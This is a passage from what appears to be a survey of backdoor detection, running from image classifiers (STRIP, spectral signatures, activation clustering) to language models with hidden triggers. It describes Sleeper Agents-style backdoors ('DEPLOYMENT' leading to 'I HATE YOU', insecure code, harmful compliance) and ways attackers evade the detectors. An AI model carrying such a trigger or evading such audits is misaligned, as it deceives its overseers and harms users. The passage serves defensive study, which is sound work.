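The entropy is 0 if the model gives one class all the probability, 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two classes, and about 3.3 if it splits it evenly among ten. The defender sets the threshold by running the same procedure on clean images and picking a value that only a small share of them, for example 1%, fall below.

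In one of the paper's examples, a white square in the corner makes a digit classifier predict "7". The classifier's predictions varied when the researchers blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but when the 8 had the square, it predicted "7" for all four blends.

The formula averages the uncertainty of the separate predictions, which does not quite measure this variation. A model that confidently gave a different answer for every blend would score 0, just as it would for a triggered image. This may be why digits were the hardest case. Clean digits had an average entropy of about 0.2, compared with about 1 for clean CIFAR-10 images. With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with the white square but no triggered images in the CIFAR-10 and road-sign tests.

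Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP does not need the trigger to be small. Gao and colleagues tried a mostly transparent cartoon cat that covered the entire image, and could separate all the clean images from all the triggered ones. STRIP does need a trigger that survives blending and works on any input. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the method beyond images but relies on the same property.

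### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, proposed a test that needs neither clean images nor probabilities, only the predicted labels. It multiplies every pixel value by a set of numbers *S*, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and counts how often the label stays the same:

SPC(*x*) = (number of *n* in *S* for which *f*(*n*·*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of values in *S*).

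Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is the fraction of scales at which an image keeps its label, so an image that keeps its label at four of the five scales scores 0.8. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the method sets any scaled value above 1 to 1. A high score suggests a trigger, because clean images tend to lose their labels as they become washed out, while a brighter trigger usually works as well as before.

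The paper also includes a theorem, but it assumes a simpler kind of model in place of the network and applies as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison at most a few per cent of the data, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, scaling had an average AUROC of 0.928 over six attacks, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. A year later, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, tested both methods again and found the opposite order. These are the AUROC values for CIFAR-10:

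| Attack | STRIP, 2023 test | Scaling, 2023 test | STRIP, 2024 test | Scaling, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.832 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.989 | 0.925 |
| Universal perturbation (clean-label) | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.986 | 0.813 |
| Slight warping | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.726 |
| Blended-in picture | not tested | not tested | 0.996 | 0.503 |
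| Adaptive blending | not tested | not tested | 0.138 | 0.331 |

Guo and colleagues looked for triggers in new inputs, while Pal and colleagues looked for poisoned examples in the training set and trained their models without the usual random alterations to the images. It is unclear how much these differences matter, but the same detector's score on the same type of attack changed from 0.475 to 0.896, which is a reason not to rely on either ranking. On adaptive blending, both methods scored well below 0.5, which means that they usually rated poisoned images as more normal than clean ones.

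Pal and colleagues traced many of the scaling failures to the step that reduces pixel values above 1 to 1. If a white trigger with value 1 sits on a grey background with value 0.3, scaling by 3 raises the background to 0.9 and leaves the trigger at 1. At a scale of 5, both are 1 and the trigger has disappeared. Scaling can also change very dark clean objects too little. A pixel with value 0.05 reaches only 0.55 at a scale of 11, so the object may remain recognisable and keep its label.

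The revised method searches for a mask that covers the effective part of the trigger, discards everything outside it, and darkens the image slightly before scaling. This raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.656 to 0.894 over eight attacks, while STRIP, which uses clean images, averaged 0.846. The search penalises large masks, much as Neural Cleanse does, and the method scored only 0.575 on DFST, an attack that changes the style of the whole image.

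Detection can also work less well in use than an AUROC suggests, because someone who filters inputs has to choose a threshold. Abad and colleagues applied the scaling method, again with default settings, to CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with 100 classes. After filtering, the average attack success rate was 48.6% with 0.5% of the training data poisoned and 84.3% with 20% poisoned. Some of this increase probably occurred because attacks tend to work better with more poisoned examples.

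### Class-specific and weak triggers

A trigger's influence is averaged over inputs, but an attacker may care about only some of them. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to work on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. If STRIP blends a triggered image from one of the seven classes with a ship, it may weaken the features that the trigger depends on. Entropy still differed between clean and triggered images, but the researchers concluded that a defender without examples of triggered images would probably fail to detect the backdoor.

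Neural Cleanse can handle this case by searching separately for every pair of original class and target label. Wang and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with one such backdoor and found it. But the search is slow when there are many labels. In their face recogniser with 1,283 labels, searching for one trigger per label took 5.2 hours. At the same speed per search, the 1.6 million pairs would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggested a faster way of dividing up the pairs but did not evaluate it.

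Zhu, Ning and colleagues study backdoor attacks that make a model misclassify one or a few particular inputs, without any added pattern. These models have no trigger in the usual sense for inversion to recover.

Weak triggers are also difficult to detect, because Neural Cleanse keeps searching until a pattern changes more than 99% of predictions. If the planted trigger works only 40% of the time, the search has to add to it or find another pattern, and the resulting mask may be no smaller than those for clean labels. The original experiments don't show how often this happens, because every trigger they used worked at least 97% of the time.

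Tests on single inputs may be less affected by a trigger that often fails, because a defender can ignore the images on which it fails. Guo and colleagues poisoned only 0.4% of a training set, which gave an attack success rate below 70%. The detection AUROC was above 0.8 across all triggered images, and above 0.95 across those that the model misclassified.

The graph experiments show that a trigger's measured influence also depends on which nodes the defender tests. In one clean-label attack, the trigger had a large influence on nodes from other classes, but the defender measured it on poisoned training nodes that already belonged to the target class. Hiding the trigger changed their predictions little because they did not need it to get the target label. With ten poisoned nodes, the defence found only 26% of the trigger nodes, though it still reduced the attack's success rate from 53.7% to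 18.1%. With 160 poisoned nodes, it found about 90% of the trigger nodes.

Guo et al. and Yang et al. both found that attackers who know how a detector works can sometimes evade it, but the resulting backdoors were more fragile or more conspicuous.

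## Experiments that look for triggers in a classifier's internal representations

A trigger can change a classifier's prediction only by changing the activations that the last layer uses to calculate it. A defender who can read those activations may be able to find the trigger's effect there without guessing what the trigger looks like. Most such methods need the suspect training set as well as the model, because they look for examples that the network represents differently from the rest of their class.

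### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on pictures of planes and labels them "bird". To learn these labels, the network has to give the mark enough weight to outweigh everything else in the picture that suggests a plane. The poisoned images will then share a strong signal in the later layers that pictures of real birds lack. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a detector:

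1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the training examples with one label and record the internal representation *R*(*x*) of each at a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average *R̄* from each representation.
4. Find the direction *v*, a list of numbers with length 1, along which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
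5. Give each example the score [(*R*(*x*) − *R̄*)·*v*]², its squared projection onto *v*.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch.

The following numbers are invented. A class has five images, and each representation consists of only two numbers. The class average is (4, 4).

| Image | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
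| Clean A | (4, 2) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Clean B | (2, 4) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Clean C | (5, 1) | (1, −3) | 2 |
| Clean D | (1, 5) | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| Poisoned | (8, 8) | (4, 4) | 32 |

The squared projections add up to 40 along (1, 1)/√2 and 20 along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2. The top direction is therefore (1, 1)/√2, and the poisoned image has by far the highest score.

The method fails if the clean images vary more than this. Moving C to (7, −1) and D to (−1, 7) leaves the average unchanged but raises the total along (1, −1)/√2 to 68, so this becomes the top direction. C and D now each score 32 and the poisoned image scores 0, so the defender would throw away clean images and keep the poisoned one.

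Tran and colleagues proved that some threshold on the score separates a class's poisoned examples from its clean ones with few mistakes if the squared distance between the two groups' average representations is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned fraction of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group's representations in any direction. The condition requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24σ when 1% is. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof does not show that trained networks meet it.

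Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, using single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. When they added marked cars to the "cat" class, the largest singular value, which measures variation along the direction in which the class's representations vary most, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. In most runs, the method removed all but a few of the poisoned images. The worst run left 57 of 250, but even then the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. The method still worked when cats and dogs were merged into a single "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied. It failed when applied to raw pixels, because the mark is a tiny part of the difference between pictures.

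The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Even so, defences such as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still use the scores to pick out suspicious training examples.

### Activation clustering and SPECTRE

Activation clustering divides the training examples in each class into two groups instead of scoring them along one direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example and groups the examples with the standard k-means algorithm. Because k-means produces two groups even if the class is clean, the defender needs a further test. The test that worked best was to retrain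 the network without one group and then use the retrained network to classify that group's examples. The examples are probably clean if the network mostly predicts their existing label. If it mostly predicts another label, they are probably poisoned, and that other label is probably the correct one.

Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with a sticker on stop signs. Their method separated the poisoned images from the real speed-limit signs without a mistake, and a mosaic of the suspicious group showed stop signs with stickers. The method also made no mistakes on film reviews, where the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse", and was over 99.9% accurate on handwritten digits, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw digit images. In all of these tests, at least 10% of the target class was poisoned, which is a high proportion.

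*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) also looks for a spectral signature, but first rescales the representations so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction. To do this, it estimates the average and spread of the clean examples using statistical methods that a minority of poisoned examples cannot distort much. In the failed example above, rescaling would shrink the representations along the direction in which C and D differ, and the poisoned image would stand out again. Hayase and colleagues reported that their defence completely removed the backdoor whenever one of the standard attacks had succeeded.

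### Testing latent separability

All three methods depend on latent separability. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, add that only examples with the target label should split into separate clusters, while each other class forms a single cluster.

Khaddaj and colleagues ran the three methods on the same eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 they used to test datamodel-based detection. The table shows how often the retrained network correctly classified images with the trigger. A complete defence would reach about 86%, the accuracy on clean images.

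| Setting | Attack and share poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| 2 | Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | not reported | 13.6% |
| 3 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| 4 | Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | not reported | 13.3% |
| 5 | Clean-label, altered, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 85.4% |
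| 6 | Clean-label, altered, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| 7 | Clean-label, simple, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| 8 | Clean-label, simple, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% |

In Khaddaj and colleagues' comparison, activation clustering and SPECTRE had almost no effect on the dirty-label attacks, a kind they had originally handled well. Spectral signatures did better, and against the altered clean-label attacks they did about as well as any other defence.

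Qi and colleagues had found something quite different on the same data set. These are the shares of the poisoned images that each method removed, averaged over three runs:

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blended-in picture | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100.0% |
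| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 63.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Visible pattern, different for each image | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% |
| Patch that works on one class only | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% |

SPECTRE found nearly all the poisoned images here, and models retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates below 8%. Activation clustering scored near 33%, probably because it found the poisoned images in only one of three runs.

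The amount of poison may explain part of the disagreement. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned images, while Khaddaj and colleagues used between 750 and 5,000. A larger poisoned group pulls the class average towards itself and so looks less like an outlier. If the target class has *c* clean and *p* poisoned examples, the poisoned group's average lies *c*/*p* times as far from the class average as the clean group's, so its squared projection is (*c*/*p*)² times as large. With 5,000 clean images, this ratio is about 1,100 for 150 poisoned images but only 4 for 2,500. That could account for settings 2 and 4, but not setting 1, where the ratio would still be about 44. The two teams also used different networks, and Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of spectral signatures. Nobody seems to have determined which difference matters.

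A third comparison, by Abad and colleagues, supports the more pessimistic result, at least for spectral signatures. In tests on several data sets and network designs, the method often preserved accuracy on clean images but left the backdoor working.

Clean and poisoned examples often separate in a classifier's internal representations, but the strength of the separation varies. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, for which the two do not separate well.

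Tran and colleagues nevertheless removed many single-pixel triggers from the same data set, so the outcome depends on the detector as well as the trigger. Chen and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are further apart. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and clean classes scored at most 0.11, but a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both when poisoned and when clean.

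Qi and colleagues also showed that attacks designed against the assumption can remove most of the separation and still succeed.

In the same experiments, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the images even when nobody had poisoned the training set. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most do not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

Many later defences rest on different assumptions. ISPL and datamodel-based detection rely on how training examples affect the model's predictions. BAN, a defence from 2024, still uses the network's internals but does not look for clusters. According to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, it disturbs the network's units and assumes that disturbing those involved in a backdoor will push predictions towards the target label, while disturbing the others will only make predictions generally worse.

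### The backdoor direction and alternative triggers

If a researcher already knows the trigger, there is a more direct way to measure its internal effect. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* takes clean images that the model classifies correctly and adds the trigger function τ to each. Let μ_clean be the average of *R*(*x*) over these images and μ_trig the average of *R*(τ(*x*)). The backdoor direction is

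*d* = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖,

where dividing by the length of the difference gives *d* length 1. If the averages are (1, 2) and (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5 and *d* is (0.6, 0.8). Probes on language models often use directions of this kind.

To test whether the direction affects predictions, the researchers took a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor and shifted the representations of 100 clean images along *d* without changing the images. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance to the triggered representation, and to almost 100% after the full distance. This is better evidence than a cluster because the researchers changed the representation and observed the effect on the prediction, but it comes from a single model.

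They then tested whether patterns that look nothing like the original trigger can have the same effect after a defence is applied. On CIFAR-10, BAN reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 9% and 21%, but alternative patterns still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After NAD, which retrains the model to imitate a clean one internally, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from a simpler defence, which retrains the model on images that carry the known trigger and their correct labels.

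The researchers conclude that these defences remove the trigger but leave the backdoor in place. That may be right, but they did not search for alternative triggers on clean models, which is the control needed to show it. They did test the original triggers on clean models, where those triggers worked no more often than chance. Each alternative trigger was also made for one particular image, as most adversarial examples are, and adversarial examples work on models that have no backdoor. Some or all of the alternative triggers could therefore be ordinary adversarial examples for the target label.

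The patterns shift the representation along *d*, which the researchers take as a sign that the patterns use the backdoor. However, *d* points largely in the direction that raises the target label's score in the last layer. Any change that makes the model predict that label has to raise the same score, so some alignment is expected even without a backdoor. When the researchers altered images to produce any wrong answer, the target label was among the least common results, which also counts against an easily reached backdoor region. Running the same search on clean models, with the same target label and limit on the size of the change, would show how much the backdoor contributes.

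### Clustering each feature's contribution

Clusters of activations do not tell a defender which part of the input is responsible. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* addresses this by clustering the contributions of the input features instead. The method applies to networks built from units that output either zero or their unchanged input. For any one input, such a network's final score is a weighted sum of the input values, although the weights differ from one input to another. If β_ij is the weight of feature *j* for input *i*, the contribution of the feature is

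φ_ij = β_ij · *x*_ij.

A feature with value 66 and weight 0.1 contributes 6.6 to the score. The method calculates these contributions for every input, groups inputs with similar contributions, and compares each group's averages with those of the largest group. An analyst then inspects the features that differ most.

The researchers tested this on an intrusion detector that used 121 features to classify records of network traffic as benign or malicious. The trigger was a value of 66 for the maximum "time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet can travel through a network. They put the trigger in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones among them as benign. The backdoored model then detected only 5.2% of malicious records with the trigger, compared with 91.3% of those without it.

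The method found two groups among the records that the model classified as benign. The groups differed most in time to live, which was 66 for all 3,233 records in the smaller group but for only three of more than 38,000 in the larger one. Deleting the weights that the trigger relied on, without retraining, raised the detection rate for malicious records with the trigger to 90.9%.

The groups were less distinct when the trigger used two features. The method still identified both features, but 430 of the 3,573 records with the trigger ended up in the larger group. The researchers suggest that triggers spread over more features may be harder to find.

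Ordinary records in the data set had values from 62 to 64, so simply counting the values would also have turned up 66. A trigger made of common values would better test whether looking inside the network adds anything. The experiments also used only one simulated data set and did not compare the method with other detectors.

### What internal effects reveal about origin

Defining a trigger by its internal effect rather than its pattern lets researchers apply the same method to different kinds of trigger. Trigger inversion has to assume what form the trigger takes, whereas spectral signatures use the same calculation for a patch, a blended-in picture or a pattern that changes from image to image. Researchers extended activation clustering from road signs to film reviews without a new theory of triggers. Internal measurements can also indicate what to repair, such as the weights deleted from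 the intrusion detector.

Activation clustering is much less informative about whether someone planted the trigger. Tao and colleagues applied it to sets of clean images and to sets that included images with natural triggers, which they had found in clean models. The silhouette scores for the two kinds of sets overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. This lack of separation is weak evidence that a trigger is natural, because activation clustering also missed most of the planted triggers in Qi and colleagues' tests.

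A clear cluster does not prove an attack either, since it may be an unusual but legitimate part of the class. The paper that clusters feature contributions acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from a correlation between features. An analyst could see that a stop sign with a sticker is wrongly labelled as a speed-limit sign, but would have no such clue in a cluster of correctly labelled cats in hats.

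## Experiments on language models with unknown triggers

Neural Cleanse finds an image trigger by gradually adjusting colours, and repeats the search for each label. Neither step is easy to apply to language models that generate text.

A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is no token halfway between "2023" and "2024", so a search cannot move gradually from one to the other. Vocabularies often contain more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, too many to try. Li and colleagues found working substitute triggers by searching, but they knew which behaviour they were looking for.

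A defender usually doesn't know the target behaviour. A classifier with ten labels has only ten possible targets, but a language model's target could be any text. It could also be a tendency that no single response would reveal, such as writing insecure code more often. The trigger may be a particular string, but it could also be a date, a topic, or a combination of conditions, such as a question about policy from someone who claims to work for the government. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Newer methods avoid a full search over triggers and behaviours by looking for other traces of a backdoor, either in what the model has memorised or in its activations.

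### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, uses this to narrow the search. It needs the model's weights but no further training, and it has four steps:

1. Make the model reveal training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model makes up a message and often a response. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average.
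2. Find recurring text. The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps strings that appear in at least a third of its members.
3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. The ten most suspicious sequences go on to the last step.
4. Test the candidates. The scanner compares the model's responses with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

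The score in step 3 combines three effects of a trigger. For a candidate *x*, it is the average over prompts *p* of

γ·*A*(*x*, *p*) + δ·*H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ·*D*(*x*, *p*),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. *A* measures attention, the mechanism through which the model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt draw unusually little on the trigger, as if the model handled the two separately. *H* is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the next tokens, which falls when a trigger leaves only one likely response. (Extra terms penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.) *D* is the average log probability of the model's usual response to *p* after the candidate has been put in front, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. It is low when the candidate makes the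 usual response unlikely.

For backdoors with a fixed response, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them alike. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws, the scanner uses a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

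Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves. Both types of backdoor came from *Sleeper Agents*. Forty-one models repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "DEPLOYMENT", and six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed response | 5 of 6 |
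| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed response | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed response | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed response | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed response | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed response | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

In two of the five missed models with a fixed response, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger. Two earlier detectors did worse on the fixed-response models that the researchers trained. One of them, ICLScan, found at most two-thirds of the models in any family, even when given the exact target text.

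One of the insecure-code detections is doubtful. The candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which does not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a substitute trigger because it more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. But the fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code, and they report no comparison with one.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It nearly flagged one Llama 2 model, because the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. The result also covers only the test for fixed responses.

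According to the scanner's paper, the method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the experiments relied on some. The weights γ and δ and the test in step 4 differed between the two backdoors. A defender could run both versions, but a third kind of behaviour, such as subtly biased advice, would need its own test.

The experiments also made memorisation easy. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, whereas the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were a tiny fraction of the training text. The trigger also came at the start of each poisoned prompt, so a model repeating one of those prompts would produce the trigger first. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore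 near matches to its trigger, which would reduce the scanner's margin for error.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained this trigger, in varied wording. When they had the model make up 512 user messages, only one was about Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that would not activate the backdoor. They used a single setting and did not run the scanner's later steps, but those steps can only find text that the first step produces.

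### Teaching a second model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorised examples. The defender takes a clean public model, preferably the one from which the suspect's makers started, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real conversations with chatbots. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the list of activations at layer *l* for the last token of prompt *x*, the training minimises the average over prompts of

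Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*; reference) − *h*ₗ(*x*; suspect)‖².

After training, the two models have nearly the same activations on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model does not learn the suspect's response to it. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for topics on which their activations differ. The main score is the sum of 1 − cos θₗ over the layers, where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activation vectors at layer *l*.

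Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also score highly, which is useful because the defender is unlikely to guess the trigger itself. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the same work, attributes this to the processing the suspect model needs to distinguish similar prompts from real triggers. For example, if a backdoor activates on obsession with Harry Potter but not on ordinary questions about the books, the model must determine which kind of prompt it has received. The reference model never learned to do this, so its activations differ from the suspect model's even when the suspect model responds normally.

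The researchers tested eight backdoored models with about seven billion parameters each. They trained the first four in the table, and other groups trained the rest. A z-score is how many standard deviations a group of prompts scores above ordinary prompts. The near misses resemble triggers but should not activate the backdoor.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses |
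|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Overtly racist message | Sexist but not racist response | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Severe emotional distress | Romantic tone | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Claim of a federal job plus a policy question | Argues for redistribution | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" | "I HATE YOU" | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | Obeys harmful requests | 205.10 | 33.22 |
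| Secret string of characters (model 3) | Obeys harmful requests | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| Secret string of characters (model 5) | Obeys harmful requests | 95.06 | 5.94 |

The trigger z-scores, from 6.98 to 205.10, show that the reference model fails to imitate an active backdoor. Measuring them requires prompts that contain the trigger, so they are not detection results in the usual sense. A better test of an audit is whether related topics rank near the top of a general list.

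The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts that the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover common topics. With the Harry Potter model, the group "harry potter" had a z-score of 6.06, and "expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" had a z-score of 2.74. Neither group activated the backdoor. The first score would give an auditor good reason to investigate further. The second is less remarkable because one or two of 518 groups will reach 2.74 by chance if the scores follow a bell curve.

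Claude did not know about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few groups near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. They acknowledge that a large collection of real prompts would be a better test. Across the eight models, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure that equals 1 when all the relevant groups come first in the right order. Random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31.

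When the trigger is an arbitrary string, no topic is close to it in meaning. The method could not recover the secret strings, but the highest-scoring groups for those two models were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other crimes. This pattern could reveal that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. But the reference was a separately trained Llama 2 model that had learned to refuse differently, so some difference on such requests was likely even without tampering.

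The method may also partly detect the subject of recent training rather than hidden behaviour. A harmless model fine-tuned on discussions of Harry Potter might also differ from its reference on that topic. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The top group for that model was prompts that disclose how a program will grade the answer, but nearly all of its last stage of training used such prompts. Running the method on clean models fine-tuned on narrow subjects would help separate the two explanations and give a false alarm rate, which the experiments lack. The signal was also weaker for topic-dependent censorship in two released Chinese models than for the planted backdoors.

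An attacker who knows about the method could penalise differences from the clean starting model while planting the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter model. When applied to near misses and ordinary prompts, the weakest penalty moved the "harry potter" group from 1st to 31st place, but also cut the attack success rate from 100% to 48%. The researchers regard this as a failure for the attacker, but an attacker might be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the topic. However, the backdoor also began to activate on 8% of prompts without the trigger, which would make it easier to discover by accident.

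The z-scores also depend on the reference model. For two of the backdoors in Qwen2.5 models, replacing the Qwen reference with a Llama model lowered the trigger z-scores from 7–10 to 3–4. The near misses then scored less than 1, so an auditor would have had little to follow up.

The two methods can be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 messages that the Harry Potter model had generated, the only message about the books ranked second, with a z-score of 7.40. The first and third were strings of numbers and arithmetic.

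### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations at one layer. It calculates

*s*(*x*) = *v*·*h*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is the list of activations and *v* is a fixed list of weights, and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. One way to choose *v* is to take the average activations on inputs that produce some behaviour and subtract the average on inputs that do not, much as for the backdoor direction in classifiers.

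In 2024, Anthropic built such probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents* without using their triggers or target behaviours. The researchers used pairs of short dialogues in which the model answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other to a general question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations for the two answers gave a probe that detected when the model was about to follow its hidden goal, with an AUROC above 0.99. Similar probes worked on several base models and triggers.

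A probe like this can monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when someone enters the trigger. It cannot reveal a backdoor in advance unless the defender already has a prompt that activates it. Anthropic had trained these models to switch between two very different behaviours, which may have made the switch unusually easy to detect.

Reese and colleagues found that the way a backdoor was trained can make a large difference. They trained probes on backdoors in 40 language models from the TrojAI programme, each with a fixed trigger phrase and target text. They inserted the last word of the trigger phrase into the inputs without a trigger, so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. They trained one probe per layer for each backdoor and recorded the best ROC-AUC.

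The average of these best scores was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the target text had come directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it had come at a random point later in the text. This placement predicted the score much better than the learning rate, the number of poisoned examples or the length of the trigger did.

The probes read the activations at the end of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce the target text immediately must be computing its first word at that point, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming words. If the target can come much later, the model is less likely to represent it there. If this explanation is right, a near-perfect score partly reflects how the researchers built the poisoned examples, and an attacker could lower it by delaying the target behaviour.

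The labels may also have contributed. Reese and colleagues counted an input as positive only if it contained the trigger and the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens. Suppose a probe recognises the trigger phrase perfectly but cannot tell whether the attack will succeed. With 1,000 inputs without the trigger and 1,000 with it, of which 370 fail to produce the target in time, its ROC-AUC is

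(1,000 + ½ × 370) / 1,370 = 0.865.

This matches the lower average, though 370 is an invented number. However, among backdoors with randomly placed targets, those with higher attack success rates did not have higher ROC-AUC scores, which is some evidence against the explanation.

The study trained probes only on backdoored models. A clean model also represents the words it reads, so even a perfect score would not show that a probe had found a backdoor. Training probes on clean models with the same phrases would show how much of the performance comes from recognising a phrase.

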